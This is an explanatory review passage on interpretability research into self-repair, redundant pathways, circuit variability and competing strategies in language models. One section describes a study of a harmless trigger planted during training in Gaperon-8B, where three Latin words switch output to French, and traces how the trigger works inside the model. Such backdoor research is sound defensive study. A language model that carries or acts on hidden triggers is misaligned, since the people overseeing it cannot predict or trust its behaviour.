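A negative slope only means that a contribution rises as the earlier signal weakens. It doesn't mean that the component opposed the answer to begin with. Three components that Ahmad and colleagues found in Mistral 7B all count as counterweights, but their fitted lines start in very different places:

| Component | Intact ($\lambda=1$) | Signal removed ($\lambda=0$) | Signal reversed ($\lambda=-1$) |
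|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron in layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | About 0 |
| Part of an attention head in layer 22 | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.39 |
| A neuron in layer 24 | About 0 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

The layer-31 neuron suppresses the answer in the intact model. Removing the signal makes it suppress the answer less, which appears as a repair of 0.40 logits. The attention head already supports the answer in the intact model and supports it more after the removal. The layer-24 neuron contributes almost nothing on average in the intact model but begins to support the answer as the signal weakens, which is close to what most people mean by a backup. Only the layer-31 neuron fits the claim that repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model.

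The same distinction applies to GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in two of the three name movers and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head that also lowered "Google" in the iPhone test, had by far the steepest slope (−0.89). Five backup name movers had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The backups as a group already favoured "Mary" in the intact model, so their growing contribution is added support, not released opposition.

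I think the two accounts disagree less than their language suggests. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew steadily as they removed one, two and then three name movers, which fits a graded response better than a switch. They were wrong about dormancy, at least for the group. Ahmad and colleagues are right that the response is mostly gradual, but their term doesn't show whether a component was helping, opposing or doing nothing.

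### How much is release and how much is support?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide the most direct evidence, because they divide self-repair into parts that add up to the total:

$$\text{repair} = R + B + N.$$

$R$ is the release of copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ comes from normalization. When the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name were removed from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Release accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalization for about 0.14.

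Release could restore at most 0.41 logits of the correct name's lead, because the copy-suppression heads lowered it by only that much in the intact model. When the researchers removed twenty or more heads, other components contributed at least twice as much to the compensation as release did.

So released copy suppression can't explain all the repair in this model, but the 0.51 isn't all new support either. $B$ includes retrieval heads that were still working and any MLP neurons that had been opposing the answer. Classifying it fully would require knowing what each component contributed before the removal.

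The balance also changes with size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the intact model | About 1.1 logits | About 0.2 logits |
| Share of the loss offset by release | About 73% | Just over 10% |
| Total repair | About 0.55 logits | About 0.12 logits |

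The small model more than compensated for the removed component's effect, while the large model compensated for about a quarter of it. If other tasks show the same pattern, ablation will understate a component's importance less in large models than in the small models where researchers first studied self-repair.

Release matters for conflict prompts because copy suppression acts on the word that the prompt supports. Suppose copying adds 2 logits to "London" and a suppressor subtracts 0.5. Removing the copying heads leaves the suppressor nothing to suppress, so London's logit falls by 1.5 instead of 2. The formula then gives 0.5 logits of self-repair, even though no other route has started copying the word.

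### Several paths to one fact

Compensation can also happen earlier, while the model is still retrieving a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for alternative sequences of layers that retrieve the same fact. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". They intervened only at the positions of the name.

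They first found the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. To do this, they copied the name's state at that layer into all later layers and checked that the model still answered "German". On average this was layer 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B.

Next, they tested which layers the name's state could skip. They passed it directly from one layer to a later one and filled the layers in between with states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Repeating this with the longest possible jump each time gave a short path of necessary layers.

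The researchers then repeated the search but allowed the path to end later. This produced a different path for 80.1% of 2,000 prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. They also joined the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative. At least one of these hybrids worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen, so some stretches of the two paths are interchangeable.

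Compensation shows that an alternative path can be sufficient on its own, but not that the paths are active together. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may not use the deeper layers in this way in a normal run, and that the alternative paths could be leftovers from training. Different paths may also share layers, so they need not be independent.

The test affects where the alternative path lies. States from the Bill Gates prompt support "English", so they create a conflict inside the model. When the researchers instead filled the skipped layers with the name's last correct state, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average. They suggest that conflicting states force the model to retrieve the fact early enough to override them. Their search takes the longest jump at each step and doesn't try every combination of layers, so it may have missed some paths.

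### Different neurons, same effect

In November 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* studied a similar question about neurons, using prompts that take two steps to answer. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". For each prompt, the study selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler prompt whose answer is the intermediate one, in this case "Simba". This made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

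The study then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had 4 neurons in the Qwen model, 7 in the Gemma model and 8 in the Llama model. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. The group a researcher reports may therefore be one of several that would have worked.

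This can happen without the neurons backing each other up, if their effects simply add. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 logits and patching any one of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. Patching any five then changes the answer, so two separate groups can each change it. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Separate groups should therefore be common when the lead is small and rare when it is large. The study found this pattern, with separate groups in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 with a larger lead. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the data, but the neurons' effects were also close to additive.

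Patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the correct answer's lead. Some of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the correct answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba.

### A trigger with no parallel path

Some behaviours have no alternative route that researchers can find. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during training. When an English text ends with three particular Latin words (nine tokens), the model continues in French.

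Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a classifier trained to distinguish French from English doesn't label as French. The final MLP block turns it into higher logits for French words and accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

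The researchers looked for a parallel path by replacing the last token's state, one layer at a time, with its state from a run with a corrupted trigger. At every layer, this removed all of the French signal when they corrupted the trigger with random noise, and about 95% of it when they used common English words. They concluded that the trigger has no redundant path through other token positions. In a further test, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens from layer 28 onwards made almost no difference.

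The middle of these layers provide the most informative evidence, because later attention heads could still have read the trigger from its other eight tokens and restored the signal, but they didn't. In the earliest layers, replacing the last token's state also damages the trigger, because the trigger's ninth token is at that position. In the final layers, the result is almost inevitable, since the model computes its next word from that state.

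The conclusion is about token positions and doesn't extend to individual components. Replacing the entire state at the last token removes every signal there, including information the model needs to write sensible text, and the altered model sometimes produced nonsense. Two sets of heads could both write the trigger signal to that position, and this test would still show a single bottleneck. To find out whether the heads in layers 3 to 7 can replace one another, researchers would have to remove them in groups while leaving the rest of the last token's state intact.

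## Tests on models whose routes are known in advance

If a test indicates that a pretrained language model has two routes to an answer, researchers usually cannot check the result independently. But they can run the same test on a model whose routes they already know, either because they built the routes in or because they trained the model on a task that needs them. Some tests pass this check, while others give a clear but wrong result.

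### A copying rule and a memorized table

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a small version of the conflict between copying and recall. Each prompt consists of a cue, six random tokens, and a repeat of one of the six. Under one cue, the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the repeated token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other cue, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the repeated token's partner in a fixed table that it memorized in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers.

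The researchers trained ten four-layer transformers from different random seeds, and seven learned both rules. They removed either the attention heads or the MLP blocks from the last three layers. In one model, removing the heads reduced copying accuracy from 100% to 0% but left accuracy on the memorized rule at 100%. Removing the MLP blocks reduced accuracy on the memorized rule to 20% and left copying accuracy at 99%. Six of the seven models showed this double dissociation. In the seventh, the memorized rule also used attention, so a task designed around two rules does not always produce two separate routes.

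With the routes confirmed, the researchers ran the ACDC circuit search on the six models, using several samples of prompts for each rule. They compared the resulting circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Transfer efficiency measures whether the connections specific to one condition are useful in another. It starts from the connections common to all conditions, adds those specific to one, and compares the gains in accuracy:

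$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition they came from}}.$$

A value of 1 means the added connections help equally everywhere, and 0 means they help only where the search found them. The table compares the two-rule models with the study's main experiment, in which five Pythia models used a single copying rule on words of different frequency.

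| | Two rules | One rule, four word-frequency groups and a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits for the same condition | 0.789 | 0.385 to 0.795 |
| Overlap between circuits for different conditions | 0.211 | 0.366 to 0.763 |
| Transfer efficiency between conditions | −0.056 | 0.81 to 0.97 |

Transfer efficiency clearly distinguishes the two cases, but overlap does not, because even two circuits for the same condition in Pythia-1.4b share only 38.5% of their connections.

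### Different circuits for the same job

In the main experiment, the models had to continue a repeated sequence, as in "A B C D … A B C", where the next token is D. The words came from four frequency groups or from a mixture of them, and the researchers extracted 75 circuits in all. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three extractions for the same group. The circuits still worked about as well on each other's test prompts as on their own.

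The search produces much of this variety. As with the toy OR gate, ACDC may keep only one of several connections that can perform the same function, and small differences between prompts can determine which one it keeps. In all but the smallest model, the connections found for at least three of the five conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly.

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

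The 75 circuits seem to be variations on a shared core rather than parallel pathways. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, whereas a separate route capable of the whole task should have preserved some accuracy. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the removed connections carried activity from a corrupted prompt, which could have disrupted a surviving route. The researchers leave open whether the models also contain independent pathways, and would test this by ablating several circuits.

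When evaluating a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the search rejected. This shortcut can make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. For the core common to all five conditions, it raised accuracy from between 12% and 62% to between 51% and 99%, depending on the model.

The two-rule control shows that the transfer test can detect separate routes when one runs mainly through attention and the other through MLP blocks. Two routes that both run through attention heads might be harder to separate. The researchers also caution that the control doesn't show whether the method would detect the competition between mechanisms that Ortu and colleagues studied in pretrained models.

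### Pathways that only an intervention activates

An inserted state can activate a route that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. The intervention then produces the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. To measure this risk, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such routes in four pretrained models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Each planted unit reads the input $x$ to a later MLP block along some direction $u$ and has the output

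$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b).$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of the benchmark's prompts, so the unit outputs zero on all of them, and the modified model behaves identically to the unmodified one until someone intervenes. If the highest value is 4.0 and the threshold is 4.2, a patched state that raises the value to 5.0 gives an output of 0.8, which the researchers scaled so that it could change the answer.

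The models had to choose "he" or "she" after sentences such as "The king from Paris said that", or "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". An intervention succeeded if it made the model give the answer for the other kind of prompt. Liu and Chen could then switch off the planted units and see whether the success depended on them.

The risk was greatest for distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction in the internal state whose value controls the answer. The search does not require the direction to act through the model's normal route. On the pronoun task, when the planted activity took some neurons outside their normal range, more than half of the lead came from the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of DAS successes. On the agreement task, that share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

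Directions found before the planting could also work through the planted pathways when applied at high strength. When Liu and Chen applied them at 0.2 to 4 times their normal strength, 31% to 77% of the successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In another test, they prevented DAS from using the part of the state that carries most of the genuine signal. It still succeeded in 12% to 26% of cases on the pronoun task in GPT-2, always through a planted pathway. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses the direction. Because Liu and Chen planted the pathways, these percentages don't estimate how common such pathways are in unaltered models.

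#### Which checks caught the wrong mechanism

Checking how far the patched state lies from states that occur on ordinary prompts worked worse than guessing on the pronoun task, because successes through the planted pathways tended to lie closer to ordinary states than successes through the genuine route did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small shift in the state can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the genuine route often needs a larger shift.

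Their own check, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks further downstream. It repeats the patched run while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If $L$ is the answer's lead after the patch, and $L_{\text{clamped}}$ its lead under this restriction, then

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ L-L_{\text{clamped}})}{L_{\text{typical}}},$$

where $L_{\text{typical}}$ is the median lead on ordinary prompts. A high value means that the answer depends on unusual activity.

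The table gives the probability that each check ranks a success through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing would give 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Check | Some neurons leave their normal range | Every neuron stays in its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest ordinary state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| HPC | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
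| HPC after also removing unusual combinations of activity | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column partly result from the test's design, since forcing neurons back into their normal range nearly switches off the planted units. The last column is a harder test because the planted signal was spread over 128 existing neurons, so only their combination was unusual. No check was reliable on every model and task in this test.

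Prevention worked better in one case, when Liu and Chen penalized DAS in GPT-2 for causing unusual downstream activity. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help much when they also kept DAS away from the genuine signal.

In unmodified models, HPC flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. This is reassuring only about pathways that push single neurons outside their normal range, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of the known wrong-mechanism successes in which every neuron stayed within its range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on the agreement task were suspicious when DAS could not use the main components of the signal. Nobody can confirm that these successes used the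 wrong mechanism, because there are no planted units to switch off. Self-repair also complicates HPC, since later components may react to the clamping.

### Who works out the answer?

A route's importance doesn't show what information it carries, even when the route is part of the model's normal operation. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) studied this in a 6.9-million-parameter model made of separate modules. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. They communicate through a shared workspace whose contents every module receives. This design is based on a theory of consciousness.

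The model needs both modules to answer "Where is the football?" The first module could send the name of the person holding it, and the second could look up that person's location in its own memory. If the first module can also read the locations, it could instead work out the football's location and send that. Both methods give the correct answer, and both fail when a researcher cuts the channel between the modules.

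He and Wu test how a model uses its first module's message by replacing that message with one from another prompt, much as in studies of entity binding. In the original prompt, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other prompt, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, a model that doesn't use the message answers "room", one that forwards a finished answer answers "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in the original prompt answers "hospital".

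The test was checked on four small networks, two built so that they could only forward an answer and two so that they had to look it up. All four answered every question correctly, and the test identified the method used in all 4,096 cases.

An ordinary swap can fail to distinguish a model that forwards an answer from one that looks it up. He and Wu trained two larger models with the same architecture, in which the first module could read both memories. For one of them, they randomized the second module's location records during training, so that only the first module could work out the answer. They then swapped in a message from a prompt that differed only in who held the football. Both models switched to that prompt's answer in all 512 cases, because forwarding and looking up gave the same result. In a test with three possible answers, one model forwarded in all 512 cases and the other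 looked up the answer in all 512.

### Two routes into one lookup

He and Wu also ran a bypass experiment, in which the modules had a second, direct connection alongside the workspace. They switched off the workspace on half of the training examples, so that the model had to learn to use the bypass. The table shows how many of 512 questions two such models answered correctly after various interventions.

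| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Bypass set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Workspace replaced with activity from other prompts | 268 | 279 |
| Bypass replaced with activity from other prompts | 240 | 304 |
| Both replaced with activity from other prompts | 109 | 124 |

Setting either route to zero did little harm as long as the other remained. This is weak evidence that the workspace is dispensable, because the models had been trained to work without it and so were robust to that ablation. Replacing a route's activity with activity from other prompts did much more damage, partly because the replacement can also supply wrong information.

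Swaps confirmed that the models used the workspace. Inserting one workspace message from another prompt changed 76 answers in the first model and 134 in the second to the answer a lookup predicted. Random noise of the same size did this for only 3 answers in the first model and 2 in the second.

Both routes affect the answer by changing the query, the signal that determines which record the receiving module looks up in its memory. He and Wu swapped only the bypass's content, which changed 266 answers in one model and 154 in the other. Restoring the original query reversed 265 of the changes in the first model and all of them in the second. It also cancelled nearly all the effects of a workspace swap. Blocking changes to the query therefore shows where the model uses the information but not which route delivered it. A researcher who didn't know about the bypass could mistake its contribution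 for the workspace's.

He and Wu swapped the contents of each route separately to measure its share of the effect. The ratio of the workspace's effect to the bypass's was 48:52 in one model and 64:36 in the other, and the two effects were nearly additive. Both routes were therefore active in the intact models, although either could be set to zero with little loss. This does not show that the routes are strictly independent, because the researchers counted changed answers and did not measure each route's contribution to the logits with the other removed.

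A model can also have a route available and barely use it. When the bypass started at zero and the workspace stayed on throughout training, no measure of the models' bypass use exceeded 5 of 512 cases.

### Rules that always agree in training

Training can also leave two rules indistinguishable. Suppose a document gives a box's colour as red five times and later as blue once, and then asks for the colour. The correct answer, blue, is both the most recent value and the rarest. If the correct answer has both properties in every training document, a model can learn to choose the most recent value, the rarest value, or a mixture of the two rules, and always answer correctly.

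Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million parameters on an artificial language with this property. To separate the rules, they kept the earliest "red" and changed the other four to "blue". The last statement stayed the same, so "blue" was still correct, but "red" was now the rarer value. They measured the resulting change in the model's preference:

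$$\Delta = \left[\log\frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{blue})}\right]_{\text{edited}} - \left[\log\frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{blue})}\right]_{\text{original}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model favours rarer values, and a negative $\Delta$ means it favours repeated values. A model that relies only on recency should show no consistent change. As a control, the same kind of edit to an unrelated part of the document changed the preference by at most 0.015.

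The researchers varied how often the old value appeared and how far the last update was from the question, for 25 settings in all, and trained three models with different random seeds for each setting. All 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate on documents like those in training, but they responded very differently from one another to the edit.

| Appearances of the old value | Average share of documents with a positive $\Delta$ |
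|---|---|
| 3 | 47.9% |
| 5 | 76.8% |
| 8 | 85.8% |
| 12 | 96.2% |
| 16 | 87.9% |

More repetition generally made the models more sensitive to rarity, but results for individual settings did not replicate across seeds. In one setting with three appearances, the share was 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% for the three seeds. In 13 of the 25 settings, it varied by more than 30 percentage points between seeds, far more than the sampling error of about 2.5 points. Testing a model on more documents would not reduce this variation, because it comes from differences between training runs.

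The training data had a more reliable effect on when the models switched to retrieval. At first, they copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end, regardless of the question. When the correct distance could take $n$ values, this shortcut was right at most $1/n$ of the time. The models replaced it with retrieval before step 1,000 when the old value appeared 16 times, but only around step 6,000 when it appeared three times.

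Testing too early can therefore give the wrong impression of the final model. In 32 of the 75 runs, a test during the shortcut phase gave a result with the opposite sign to the final test. Waiting for retrieval to develop wasn't always enough. In one run, the retrieval circuit formed around step 4,600, but the preference between rare and repeated values didn't reverse until around step 12,000, with no change in accuracy.

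Models can still consistently learn one of two rules when the training data don't distinguish them. In eight of He and Wu's models, one module (the first in four models, the second in the other four) could read both memories and work out the whole answer alone. The training data didn't require the modules to share the work, but all eight models learned to combine the first module's message with a lookup in the second module's memory. The architecture or the training procedure evidently favoured that method. A modest disagreement in the data reversed the preference. When the researchers randomized the second module's records in a quarter of the relevant training examples, all four models they trained forwarded the answer in most cases.

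### Strategies that compete and share parts

A model can also change strategy during training while keeping many of the same components. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found this in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Each training prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

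The model could therefore find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label, which is a form of in-context learning. It could also memorize which label belongs to which character. The memorized strategy that it learned was a hybrid, because it worked only if the correct label also appeared somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call it context-constrained in-weights learning. They used these tests to separate the strategies:

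| Test | Change to the prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The labels become 0 and 1 | Whether the model can copy a label it has not memorized for that character |
| Memorized strategy | The correct label appears, but no character matches the one to be labelled | Whether the model can select the memorized label without a matching example |
| Flip | The two characters exchange labels | Which strategy decides the answer when they disagree |

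The flip test is a conflict prompt, and the other two tests are single-source baselines. In-context learning appeared first and determined most answers on the flip test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the model performed above chance on both baselines, while its flip-test answers shifted towards the memorized labels. In-context learning later faded, and the model then always gave the memorized label on the flip test.

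The second layer hardly changed when the model switched strategies. In both strategies, its heads find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. The strategies differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, first-layer heads attach information about each character to the label that follows, so the second layer can find the label next to the matching character. For the memorized strategy, they attend to their own position, and the second layer finds the label directly.

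Singh and colleagues tested which layer the switch between strategies occurs in by combining weights from different stages of training. Once the second layer had first formed, replacing it with its final version hardly changed the model's behaviour. Freezing the first layer at any stage stopped the switch. Both results indicate that the switch occurs in the first layer.

Further ablations showed that the final memorized strategy depended strongly on both layers. Removing the first layer's direct effect on the output lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Removing its influence on where the second layer attends, through the signals that mark each position, lowered accuracy to 57.5%, and removing its influence on what the second layer copies lowered it to 59.3%. Guessing would give 50%. A one-layer model can learn the memorized strategy, so the task doesn't require this dependence.

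The shared layer also made the strategies help each other. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning developed slowly by itself and much faster while the memorized strategy was also forming. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". But if the memorized strategy formed too quickly, in-context learning did not emerge. When they used the same image for the matching example and the character to be labelled, the memorized strategy lost its long-term advantage and in-context learning persisted.

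This is a difficult case for a test of parallel pathways. Each strategy can produce an answer alone, and a conflict prompt separates them cleanly. But removing the second layer would disable both, so it could not show whether one strategy can take over from the other.

### How far small models bear on large ones

Tests on small models can show that a mistake is possible, but not how often it happens in a large model. Results from larger models support some of the findings. In the Pythia models, different circuits worked interchangeably at every size up to 1.4 billion parameters. The share of a circuit's connections that were common to all conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest, so comparing circuits by their connections may become more misleading as models grow.

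He and Wu also tried their three-answer swap on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named an owner and then had to look up that person's locker code in a new table. Swapping the internal state at the name raised the number of answers consistent with a lookup from 12 to 71 out of 128. The researchers knew where to intervene because the model had written out the name, whereas a fact recalled inside a large model has no such obvious location.

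The evidence about training is harder to extend. Ordinary text contains some documents in which the most recent value isn't the rarest, and He and Wu's results suggest that a minority of such examples can be enough to determine what a model learns. Variation between seeds is also still a concern for large models, because researchers can rarely afford to train one several times, and a conflict test on a single model can't separate the effects of the model's training data from those of its random seed.
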